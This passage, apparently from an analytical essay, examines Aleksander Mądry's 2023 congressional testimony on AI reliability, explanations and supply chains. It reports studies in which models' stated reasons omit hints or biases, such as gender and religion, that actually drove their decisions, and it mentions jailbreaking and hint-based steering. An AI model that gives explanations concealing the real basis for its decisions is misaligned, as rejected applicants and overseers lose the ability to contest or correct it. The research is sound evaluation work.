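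Merve Hickok asked much more of Congress. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hickok (2023) called for legislation to make algorithms more transparent, limit their bias and hold technology companies accountable. She wanted the White House Office of Management and Budget to move ahead with its long-delayed rules for federal agencies that use AI. She described Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for an agency to assess these issues as "a good starting point". She also urged members to hear from experts who wanted an "Algorithmic Safety Bureau" and from people whom biased systems had wrongly identified or denied jobs or credit.

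Hickok and Mądry described very similar harms. She told Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, that one system's mistaken decision would become an input to another system, until some people were completely locked out of resources and opportunities. The high-school graduates in Mądry's example are also locked out, but because many products share the same fault. Hickok concluded that the country needed guardrails before these systems were embedded in public and private services, while Mądry wanted to find out first what the companies were doing.

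IBM's Crowder (2023), in *Opening Statement*, asked Congress to renew and enlarge the National Quantum Initiative, which began in 2018 with $1.27 billion, and compared it with $15 billion of planned public investment in China. He also recommended that every company appoint a lead official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, as IBM had done. He accepted that countries would need suitable regulation too, but his concrete advice on AI was for companies to supervise themselves, which would do little to reassure anyone who shared Mądry's fear that they would put profit first. An ethics board at a company that makes hiring software may also know very little about the base model the company buys from another firm.

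### What he asked for and what he left out

Mądry's requests were broad, apart from those for questions to companies and more expertise in government. He wanted policymakers, engineers and teachers to help users check what AI systems tell them. He called for a "robust technical and legal framework" for decisions made by AI, and noted that researchers were still working on one. Above all, he wanted a national discussion of what AI should and should not do. He expected it to be difficult and thought it should start at once.

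He did not endorse a bill, propose a new agency or set deadlines, and he did not suggest that companies should need a licence to build or release powerful models. On the supply chain, where his analysis was most original, he put the main policy choices to the subcommittee as questions, such as whether every company in the chain should have to meet a set of specifications or tell the others how it designed its part. He said lawmakers would probably have to decide soon, but he did not say what he would decide. His collaborators made specific proposals that August in a newsletter post that he did not sign.

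There is a good case for this restraint, because ChatGPT was still very new and anyone designing a licensing system that month would have been guessing which models and companies it needed to cover. But a request for discussion is also easy to grant. Before closing the hearing, Mace promised further ones, which gave Mądry the conversation he had asked for without committing anyone to further action.

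### How the committee and the press reported it

The first official account, the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (2023), was entirely about Mace's speech. The committee's summary the next day, *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), quoted Mądry only on the idea that AI will spread as it becomes easier to use. It joined sentences from the beginning and end of his oral statement into one continuous quotation. The summary doesn't mention the supply chain or Hickok, the Democrats' witness, and the only members it highlights are Republicans.

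Journalists tended to make Mądry sound keener on immediate regulation than he was. Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* says he implored Congress to move quickly to set boundaries, but omits his warning against rushing. It also credits him with the phrase "social media on steroids", when he was agreeing with Mace's comparison. Broadband Breakfast's *Oversight Committee Members Concerned About New AI, As Witnesses Propose Some Solutions* (2023) also presents the experts as calling for more regulation, though it includes Mądry's view that the government should check companies' objectives.

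MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the witnesses "unanimously agreed" on the need for guardrails before AI came into widespread use. That is hard to reconcile with Mądry's opening point that companies and the public were already adopting AI broadly.

The reporters had some basis for what they wrote, since Mądry called regulation a very important tool and said that the government needed to "step up". MIT News came closer to his position by describing the questions to companies as a precursor to regulation. But its article takes "abdicate" to refer only to overseeing big technology companies, and leaves out his wish for the government to do more with AI itself.

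The supply chain got less attention. MIT News explained it at some length, and MeriTalk quoted Mądry's short written summary of it. A Politico newsletter piece about the dominance of large technology companies quoted his remark that "very few players" would be able to compete. NTD, which covered the House and Senate hearings together, quoted only his observation that AI was no longer science fiction.

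Hickok's organisation, CAIDP, quoted the closing remarks of Mace and Connolly as signs that members shared her view that the country was not ready. Connolly had named both Hickok and Mądry when he said there was a need for "some Federal intervention". The law firm Wilson Sonsini reproduced Mądry's list of questions for its corporate clients and advised them to be ready for Congress to ask those questions.

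## Have his claims about unreliable AI and its explanations held up?

Mądry's warnings about how AI fails have held up better than his claim to Congress that it merely mimics reasoning. Recent models still make mistakes on questions that resemble famous ones, people can still steer them towards a chosen answer, and the reasons models give don't reliably show what led to their decisions. But by November 2026, an AI model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

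### Feathers, gold and countries beginning with V

In his March statement, Mądry called AI systems "often brittle" because they rely too heavily on their training data. He said a model may hallucinate, or make up an answer, when a question is unfamiliar, and may mistake a new question for a familiar one and answer that instead.

His example of the second mistake was ChatGPT's answer that a pound of feathers and two pounds of gold weigh the same. The classic riddle, which compares one pound of each, appears many times in the training data, and Mądry thought the resemblance had probably led ChatGPT to the wrong answer.

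ChatGPT also told him that no country's name starts with V, which overlooks Vanuatu, Venezuela and Vietnam, as well as Vatican City. When asked to confirm, it said it was sure, although a new country might have appeared since its training data ended in September 2021. Mądry gave this in a footnote as an example of a confident wrong answer and did not explain the cause. The error probably has more to do with how language models process text than with unfamiliar material, since the training data must have mentioned Vietnam many times. Models split text into chunks that are often whole words, so they have no direct access to the letters in a name, and people write about Vietnam far more often than they list countries by initial.

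Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) have since tested the feathers-and-gold mistake properly in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and Friday is just a day of the week. They put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but 50.7% of the altered ones, and about nine in ten of their errors on the altered ones came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

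The experiment also supports Mądry's explanation. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and get the altered version wrong.

These results probably understate what current AI can do. The researchers ran every model without extended reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models now do before they answer, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% across the two kinds of question. Developers have also released stronger models since. But all nine models tested did significantly worse once the trick was removed, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are both far more capable than the version of ChatGPT that Mądry tried.

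Something similar happens with pictures, which are closer to Mądry's own research. Fascendini and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tomer Ullman showed AI models two lines arranged like a famous optical illusion. The lines in the original illusion are equal, but Ullman's were plainly different lengths, and the models still reported an illusion.

Invented answers seem to be getting less common. The developer Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in its model Claude Sonnet 5, compared with Sonnet 4.6, but this compares two of the company's own products and gives no rate of false answers for users to expect. Mądry had expected errors to become less frequent as AI improved, but he warned that blind faith in the models would still lead to unexpected failures. Fewer errors may even encourage that faith if people stop checking after a long run of correct answers.

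### Steering a model

Mądry next claimed that people could manipulate a model by choosing their words carefully. Users had already coaxed chatbots into declaring love, making threats and producing inappropriate content, in most cases harmlessly. He called this "prompt engineering", a term that now usually means writing good instructions. Most people would call what he described "jailbreaking".

However, Mądry defined the weakness more broadly than jailbreaking, as any case in which a malicious person manipulates a query to get the output they want. Researchers can measure a mild version of this quite easily. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Young asked each question plainly and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a particular answer, for 41,832 runs in all. The hints changed the answer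 in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those that included a hint.

The 29% figure comes from exam questions, and nobody was trying to extract anything dangerous, so it is weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. It does show that an irrelevant remark can change a model's answer. That could matter to a company that uses a model to read job applications, because applicants could include such remarks.

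AI developers have made their models harder to misuse, though progress is uneven. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than its predecessor overall, but was slightly more susceptible to harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers normally write when they build a product on the model.

Anthropic also relies on protections beyond the model's own behaviour. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A company that could count on its model to refuse every dangerous request would have little reason to take these measures. Mądry was right that the vulnerability would persist, but his examples now seem rather mild compared with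 the misuse developers are trying to prevent.

### Asking a chatbot for its reasons

Mądry noted that the law sometimes requires whoever makes a decision to justify it to the person affected. We can ask a human decision-maker for their reasons, but Mądry called it "misguided" to treat a chatbot the same way and accept whatever plain-English explanation it produces. He argued that people readily believe text that sounds human, and that even experts don't know exactly why ChatGPT generates what it does. A lender could therefore give an applicant a chatbot's fluent explanation without anyone knowing whether it was true.

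He didn't spell out why a chatbot's account of itself would be wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a possible reason: a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without any extra information about how it reached that answer. If so, the explanation is just more plausible text, and a plausible explanation of a hiring decision would mention skills and experience.

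People also misreport their own motives, but a model is much easier to test than a person because researchers can change one detail of an application and rerun the decision as often as they like.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked it to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited the candidates' skills, personalities and ages. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If the explanations had been accurate, the model would still have usually chosen the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

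Newer models have the same problem, though the known effects are smaller. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They added or removed one detail at a time, looking for details that consistently shifted decisions but rarely appeared among the models' stated reasons.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, but its stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

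Most of the hiring effects Arcuschin and colleagues found were also between three and five points. About a third of all the effects had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. The models also cited many of the other factors the researchers examined. Still, a gap of 3.7 points would affect many applicants at a large lender, and none of them could discover it by reading their own explanation.

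Researchers use planted hints to roughly estimate how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They take only the cases in which a hint changed the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Young's experiment extended one that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two fairly small models.

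| Model | How often its reasoning mentioned a hint that changed the answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Chen and colleagues, cited by Young |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Chen and colleagues, cited by Young |
| 12 open-weight models | 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model | Young |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.5% | Luo and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.0% | Luo and colleagues |

The studies used different questions and criteria for what counts as a mention, so small differences between rows mean little. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But even the best model failed to mention about one decisive hint in ten. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion did not make their explanations more complete. When Luo and colleagues tried this, the mention rates for their two models fell to 1.9% and zero.

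Some of the missing information appears in the working that reasoning models write out before their final answer, where the user may not look. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A rejected applicant who received only the final answer would get the less informative text.

The best evidence against Mądry's position comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model would then predict the first one's verdict on a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

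Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the observer's accuracy and perfect prediction. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some useful information about themselves, contrary to the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

Yet between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, with the explanation that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it swerved. An engineer studying a model's general behaviour could tolerate some misleading explanations. A legal duty to explain is harder to satisfy because it applies to each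 person separately, and an applicant who receives a misleading explanation does not benefit from the accurate ones given to others.

A model's explanation can also be wrong in a way that readers can check against the source text. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to pick an option from several short profiles, then to name one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the answers that named a specific fact, the profile did contain it. Where the fact was absent, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. A second group showed no clear effect, although that test may have been too small to detect one.

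A true reason can be useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines refusals that have more than one cause. Suppose a lender's rules exclude an applicant for both low income and high debts. A chatbot that gives low income as the reason is correct, but if the applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, the lender will still refuse because of the debts.

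In that research, a separate set of rules makes the decision and the language model only explains it. This avoids much of the difficulty Mądry described, since anyone can compare the explanation with the rules. It also gives up the flexibility that makes a language model attractive for such decisions.

Luo and colleagues, most of them at MIT, instead change the decision to fit the explanation. They ask a model for a decision and its reasons, delete every detail that the reasons did not mention, and ask again in a fresh conversation. In the nursing example, this would remove the candidates' genders before the second decision. On the questions with hints, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations cited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other. The method depends on a second AI model identifying and deleting the right details,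 and on the first model citing the same factors both times.

Methods like these could become part of the technical and legal framework that Mądry asked for. He was right on the narrower point that a regulator should not accept a chatbot's explanation as proof of why someone was refused, though it can be a useful clue. He expected the real reasons to be much harder to find once several companies' models contributed to one decision.

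### Can AI reason?

Mądry's March statement describes AI tools as "simply pattern extractors" and cites an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang that compares ChatGPT to a blurry, compressed image of the web. Mądry put "reasoning" in quotation marks, with a footnote acknowledging that researchers disagreed about whether the word applied to ChatGPT. He was blunter in June, telling the Senate subcommittee that AI does not reason but "merely mimics reasoning—at least as of now". He was arguing for public "AI literacy", so that people would resist the natural tendency to treat AI as human.

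He was wise to add "at least as of now". Before releasing Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic used the underlying model to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The work took 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this was not a discovery.

Anthropic reports that, during the same tests, the model also solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

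These results rule out one reading of Mądry's remark, that AI can produce text that looks like reasoning but cannot reason. A proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, however persuasive it sounds. The model also could not have copied its solutions to the black-hole problems from its training data, because those problems were still open.

They don't show that Claude reasons as a mathematician does, or settle what "reasoning" should mean. "Pattern extractor" may even still be accurate as a loose description of how a language model learns. The word "simply" is the problem, because someone who took Mądry literally might have concluded that such systems would never solve an open scientific problem. He was trying to stop lawmakers from overestimating chatbots. OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning about a year after the June hearing.

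His warning about human intuition has held up much better. Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 people, who answered 80.5% of the altered versions correctly but only 50.5% of the real ones, the opposite of the pattern the researchers found in AI. We expect someone who can solve a hard riddle to manage the easy version, which is usually right for people but much less reliable for language models. A model's solution to an open problem in physics is therefore weak evidence that it will read a loan application sensibly.

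A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's account of how it formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most uses of AI lack such a check. A rejected job applicant, for example, may have only the chatbot's explanation to go on.

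## Why did he think AI works badly when built in layers?

Mądry thought companies could not stack AI models as safely as they stack ordinary software. In his March statement he gave three reasons, each in only a sentence or two and without an example. Connected models change one another's behaviour, they may share mistakes without anyone knowing, and they come with no guarantee of how well they will work. Later research strongly supports his point about shared mistakes. Mathematics he published with collaborators in 2025 shows how another kind of error can build up along a chain of models, but not how quickly this happens in commercial products.

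### What goes into a hiring tool

In Mądry's diagram, a hiring tool builds on specialised models, which all build on one base model. Suppose an employer records a job interview. One model turns the recording into text, another condenses the text to a page, and another picks out facts such as the applicant's last job. The hiring tool combines the results into a recommendation, which is all the employer sees. Several companies may have built these parts, and the diagram leaves room for a further tool that relies on a different base model.

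Mądry wrote that this structure made "perfect economic sense", because neither the employer nor its software suppliers could afford to build a base model. A base model has already learned a great deal from general material, so a developer needs far less data and computing power to teach it something new, according to Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) in *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI*, a newsletter post that Mądry did not sign. They call the transcriber and the summariser "midstream" models, which spare the maker of the hiring tool from working out how to get a good summary from GPT-4.

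According to the same post, when some firms build on a strong base model, customers come to expect that quality from every firm. A firm that has relied on its own weaker model must then either join the supply chain or spend heavily to keep up.

Outsourcing in AI is much older than ChatGPT. Hopkins and colleagues trace it to public datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and to services such as Mechanical Turk, through which researchers pay people online to label data. Researchers later began adapting existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. Hopkins and colleagues regard this division of labour as a sign of a healthy industry, because it cuts costs and lets companies specialise. Mądry is one of the paper's six authors, so his testimony is not a case against AI supply chains as such.

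Mądry thought AI was poorly suited to being built in layers, unlike conventional software, which "works well when deployed through many layers". A payroll program, for example, may rely on a database, which relies on an operating system. Each layer has a defined job, and a function that sorts a list of names will sort it correctly no matter which program calls it.

This is a little generous to conventional software, which also breaks when a supplier changes a component. But a programmer who has the code can usually trace the failure to a particular line. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a large neural network, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers at once.

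### Connected models behave differently

Mądry's first technical reason was that AI systems interact in a "non-modular" way, meaning that connecting two of them may change how each behaves.

The company selling the summariser might test it on interview transcripts typed by people and get very good results. In the hiring tool, however, the transcripts come from a machine. If the transcriber handles one applicant's accent poorly, it may garble a sentence about her last job. A recruiter reading that sentence would notice something was wrong, but the summariser, which was tested on few such sentences, may turn it into a fluent, false statement. The summariser now makes more errors than it did in testing, although nobody has changed it, and it also hides the transcriber's mistake. This is another case of distribution shift, this time caused by the developer connecting the two models.

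Developers can also combine components by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a base model on their own, more specialised data. Hopkins and colleagues compare modular parts to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. If a fine-tuned hiring model rejects too many older applicants, its developer cannot extract the base model from it to check whether the fault was already there. The developer could test the original base model, but this would only show how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

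### Models that make the same mistakes

Mądry also warned of "hidden data overlaps or correlations" that can stop a composite system from working as expected. These overlaps and correlations matter most when a developer uses one model to check another.

Suppose an employer knows that its screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. It buys a second tool with the same error rate from another company and turns away only the applicants both tools reject. If the tools' mistakes are unrelated, the employer will wrongly reject just 1% of good applicants. But if both companies trained their tools on the same flawed data, the tools may reject the same 10%. The second tool then adds no protection, and its agreement with the first makes the employer more confident in the wrong decisions.

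There is now good evidence that language models share errors surprisingly often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the two models agreed in 60% of such cases, compared with the third expected from random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

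Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Some of this may reflect faulty questions, because if the official answer is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But faulty questions can't easily explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A developer who bought both models would have gained almost no variety.

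Kim and colleagues also tested models on hiring. They had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairs themselves for comparison. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated. For two typical models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because any quirk in a human rating would make all the models appear to err in the same direction.

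They then simulated a job market in which firms hire for the same job and each interviews the quarter of applicants its model ranks highest. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and three quarters of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each of the 20 firms used a model picked at random, around 20% of applicants still got none.

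The 20% figure doesn't measure unfair treatment, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and 20 careful recruiters might have rejected them too. But it suggests that Mądry's argument was, if anything, too narrow. In his example, applicants from one high school struggled to find work because every employer's software inherited a flaw from the same source. In the simulation, some applicants were rejected by every firm even though the firms used different models.

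The same problem affects AI systems that grade other AI systems' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between AI judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. A company that asks three models from different providers to approve a summary therefore has less assurance than it might think.

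It's less clear that Mądry was right to suggest overlapping data as the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even across two different kinds of AI judge. The possible reasons it lists include shared training material, all the judges reading instructions too literally, and all of them hesitating to award top marks, but its data could not separate these explanations. For an employer buying a second tool, the cause matters less than the risk that a tool from a different supplier may make the same errors.

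### No guarantee to build on

Mądry's remaining technical reason was that AI systems, even very large ones, "do not provide performance guarantees". He meant guarantees backed by reliable testing and auditing.

A bridge engineer can work out what a bridge will hold from the load each cable can bear, but the maker of the hiring tool cannot work out its accuracy from its parts with the same confidence. If the transcriber, summariser and fact extractor each handled 95% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be right for about 86% of applicants. If their mistakes fell on the same people, the figure could be as high as 95%. (Shared mistakes help here, although they are harmful when one model checks another.) But a supplier's 95% comes from its own test data and may not hold for the employer's applicants.

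According to Cen and colleagues, providers often update base models unexpectedly or without documentation, and developers have to adjust their products to keep them working. A hiring tool that passed every test in spring might start to misjudge applicants in summer because the updated base model writes summaries in a different style. Providers sometimes withdraw a model altogether, as OpenAI did with Codex, its model for writing computer code.

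Mądry warned that a product could fail even if every company in its supply chain did its own job carefully. Testing the base model alone would not reveal such a failure. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that safety evaluations should account for how effects spread through a supply chain.

### Drawing the supply chain as a graph

Mądry and five co-authors set out to put these ideas into mathematical form. Hopkins and colleagues presented the result at a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2025. They describe a supply chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point, or node, is a model or a dataset, and an arrow from one node to another means that a developer used the first to make the second. A component's parents are the nodes with arrows leading directly into it. Its ancestors are its parents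 and everything further upstream that leads to it.

One of their examples is a line of four nodes. A tool that reads scanned documents feeds a tool that extracts text, which feeds a model that predicts how good a candidate is, which feeds a hiring tool. The hiring tool has one parent and three ancestors.

The graph allows precise definitions of some problems that Mądry had described only loosely to Congress. One is a *hidden interaction*. If a developer knows its product's ancestors only up to a certain number of steps back, which Hopkins and colleagues call *m*, any interaction between ancestors further back is hidden from it. For example, a company might fine-tune a base model on a dataset it bought, without knowing that the dataset was partly copied from the base model's training data. The product may then be overconfident about whatever appears in both, and the company has no reason to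 look for the problem.

Formally, *dispersed control* exists when some change to the components upstream of a given component, within *m* steps, would alter that component's behaviour in a way that no change to the component itself could reverse. For instance, if the text extractor stopped passing on the dates of an applicant's previous jobs, the maker of the hiring tool could not recover them by adjusting its own model and would have to find another supplier.

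A *cycle* is a path of arrows that leads back to where it started. For example, people use a language model to write résumés and articles, these end up on the web, and the model's developer collects them to train the next version. Repeating this many times could make all the text more alike. It might also make a hiring tool worse at telling applicants apart, though Hopkins and colleagues do not test this.

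Their definition of non-modularity is less successful. It counts a supply chain as non-modular if two different sets of components could produce exactly the same final behaviour, so that nobody could tell from the product alone which components made it. But ordinary software meets this definition too. A program that adds one and then two gives the same answers as one that adds two and then one. The definition leaves out the difference that a programmer can open ordinary software and read its steps, but can't do the same with AI. It also doesn't cover Mądry's claim to Congress that a component may change its behaviour when a developer connects it to another. The paper gives no separate definition for his point about missing guarantees.

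### How errors in explanations grow

Mądry told the subcommittee that working out how an AI system reached a conclusion becomes much harder when systems are layered. Hopkins and colleagues tested this idea with a theorem about explanations that a developer calculates from a model's behaviour, so the result does not depend on whether a chatbot's account of itself can be believed.

The method is to change an input very slightly and measure how much the output changes. It might show, for example, that an extra year of experience raises an applicant's score by six points. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "locally linear" explanation because it treats the model as a straight line for inputs close to one applicant's. LIME, a popular technique of this kind, tries many small changes and fits the best line to the results, so its answer is always an estimate.

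The maker of a hiring tool can do this for its own model, but one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, so doing it for its suppliers' models would cost too much. Instead, it asks each supplier for an explanation and multiplies the results together. Suppose an extra year of experience raises a supplier's "seniority" rating by two points, and each of those points raises the hiring score by three. The extra year then adds six points to the hiring score. If both companies overestimate by 10%, they will report 2.2 and 3.3, and the combined figure will be 7.26, which is 21% too high. Another supplier in the chain with the same error would make it 33% too high.

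The theorem turns this into a general limit for a chain of *d* models, where model 1 is the hiring tool and model *d* is furthest upstream. Let *e* be the average squared error of an explanation, meaning the squared gap between the estimate and the exact answer, summed over all its entries. Then

e₁ ≤ C₃^(d−1) × e_d + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃^(d−2))

The first part is the error at the source, multiplied by C₃ once for every further model in the chain. The second part is the new error that each of those models adds, which later models also multiply. C₃ depends on how strongly the models react to changes in their inputs and on how imprecise each company's estimates are. In the paper's proof, it equals C₁ + kσ², where C₁ caps the square of any model's reaction, σ² is the variance of the errors in each estimate, and k is the size of the table of numbers that makes up the explanation. C₄ equals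 C₂ × kσ², where C₂ caps the squared size of the true explanations.

If C₃ = 2, C₄ = 0.01 and the error at the source is 0.01, the limit is 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 with two models and 8 × 0.01 + 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 0.15 with four. These numbers are illustrative, and the limit depends heavily on C₃, as the table shows for the same C₄ and source error.

| Models in the chain | Limit if C₃ = 0.5 | Limit if C₃ = 1 | Limit if C₃ = 2 |
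|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 10.23 |

The limit therefore grows exponentially only if C₃ is above 1. It rises in equal steps if C₃ is exactly 1 and levels off if C₃ is below 1. But a value below 1 also means that each model dampens the changes it receives. The true effect of an extra year of experience then shrinks along the chain too, so a small error may still be large in comparison.

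Hopkins and colleagues describe a case in which errors grow even though every model simply passes on what it receives. The correct explanation therefore gives equal weight to every input. But each company's estimates are slightly off, and multiplying them makes some inputs look more and more important than others as the chain gets longer. In this case C₁ is 1, and C₃ is slightly more than 1, depending on how imprecise the estimates are. If C₃ were 1.01, four models would multiply the source error by only about 1.03. Exponential growth at that rate would hardly matter in a chain as short as the one in Mądry's diagram.

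The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The models form a single line, so each has only one supplier.
- Each model responds smoothly to small changes in its input, and the changes used to calculate the explanation are vanishingly small.
- There are fixed caps on how strongly any model reacts (C₁) and on the size of the true explanations (C₂).
- The errors in each company's estimates are random, average out to zero, have the same variance, and are independent of everything upstream.
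- The errors in the combined explanations also average out to zero. (The printed theorem instead requires the models' *inputs* to average zero, but the proof relies on the condition about errors, so this looks like a slip.)
- Each company's table of errors has the same size, an assumption that only makes the formula simpler.

The assumption about random errors is probably the most favorable to the suppliers. If every company used the same flawed method, their errors could all be in the same direction, as in the example with two overestimates of 10%, and might grow faster than the theorem allows.

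The theorem assumes smooth responses, which excludes much of Mądry's own example. A summariser takes in and produces text, and text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The theorem fits a chain of models that pass each other numbers, such as credit scores, better than it fits a chain of language models.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude from the theorem that if the law requires a company to explain its AI's decisions, policymakers must either keep supply chains short and narrow or demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as chains grow. In the example above, a chain of four models could match the 0.03 limit of a chain of two only if the source error and C₄ both fell from 0.01 to 0.002, with C₃ still at 2. That standard would be hard to impose on a base-model provider, which may not know how long its customers' chains are.

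A developer can now also shorten the chain by using one general-purpose model to transcribe an interview, summarise it and extract the facts. This would remove several steps at which errors can build up, but the developer would depend even more on a single supplier.

Errors also compound outside AI. *Adapting for AI* (Cen, 2025) lists two older problems related to the theorem. Rounding errors build up in long calculations, and in ordinary supply chains the "bullwhip effect" turns small changes in what shoppers buy into large swings in factory orders. Manufacturers cope with the bullwhip effect partly by sharing sales figures with their suppliers. AI companies could also share more, and if they gave customers enough access to explain a whole system directly, the errors would not multiply.

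### A test on small networks

Hopkins and colleagues simulated supply chains to see whether the problem also arises outside the theorem's conditions. They replaced the single line of models with a tree, in which each model could have several suppliers, and those suppliers had suppliers of their own. Each model was a small neural network that took in 12 numerical features of a made-up "applicant", along with the outputs of the model's suppliers, and produced a single score.

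The researchers ran 50 trials, each with freshly generated data and newly trained models, and explained the results for 100 applicants per trial. They calculated every explanation two ways. They produced the "end-to-end" version by applying LIME to the whole system at once, as a single company with full access could. They produced the "supply-chain" version by combining separate explanations from every model.

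The two versions pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains grew longer and as each model had more suppliers. The typical squared difference between them also rose. It seemed to shrink slightly in the tenth of cases where they matched best, but it was already tiny there.

Hopkins and colleagues also measured how much rejected applicants would have to improve to change the decision if they followed the explanation and worked on the factor it ranked as most important. Applicants who followed the supply-chain explanation consistently had to improve more than those who followed the end-to-end one, and the gap grew with the length and width of the chain. In a real hiring system, an applicant could spend a year on a qualification that counts for little.

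This is evidence that the theorem's basic pattern doesn't depend on having a single line of models. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. The end-to-end explanation was itself a LIME estimate based on 50 or 100 samples, so part of the gap may come from noise in the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that they did not train the models realistically, but argue that this is unimportant because they were studying the explanations, not the quality of the predictions. That is a fair defence of the pattern. But training affects how sharply a model reacts to its inputs, and therefore how quickly the errors grow, so the simulation is not a sound basis for predicting how misleading a commercial product's explanations will be.

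### Fairness choices that customers inherit

The paper's other case study is about decisions that a base model's developer makes on everyone else's behalf. For example, a developer might train its model to ignore an applicant's sex, but a company that builds a medical tool on that model may need to consider sex because it affects the risk of many diseases.

Earlier research, including a 2022 paper that Mądry co-wrote, had shown that a downstream developer can often undo such a choice by fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues agree, but show that it can have a price. In their theory, the base model turns each input into a set of features, and fine-tuning only changes the weight that the downstream model gives to each one. They find that

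(ε_v ÷ ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₆

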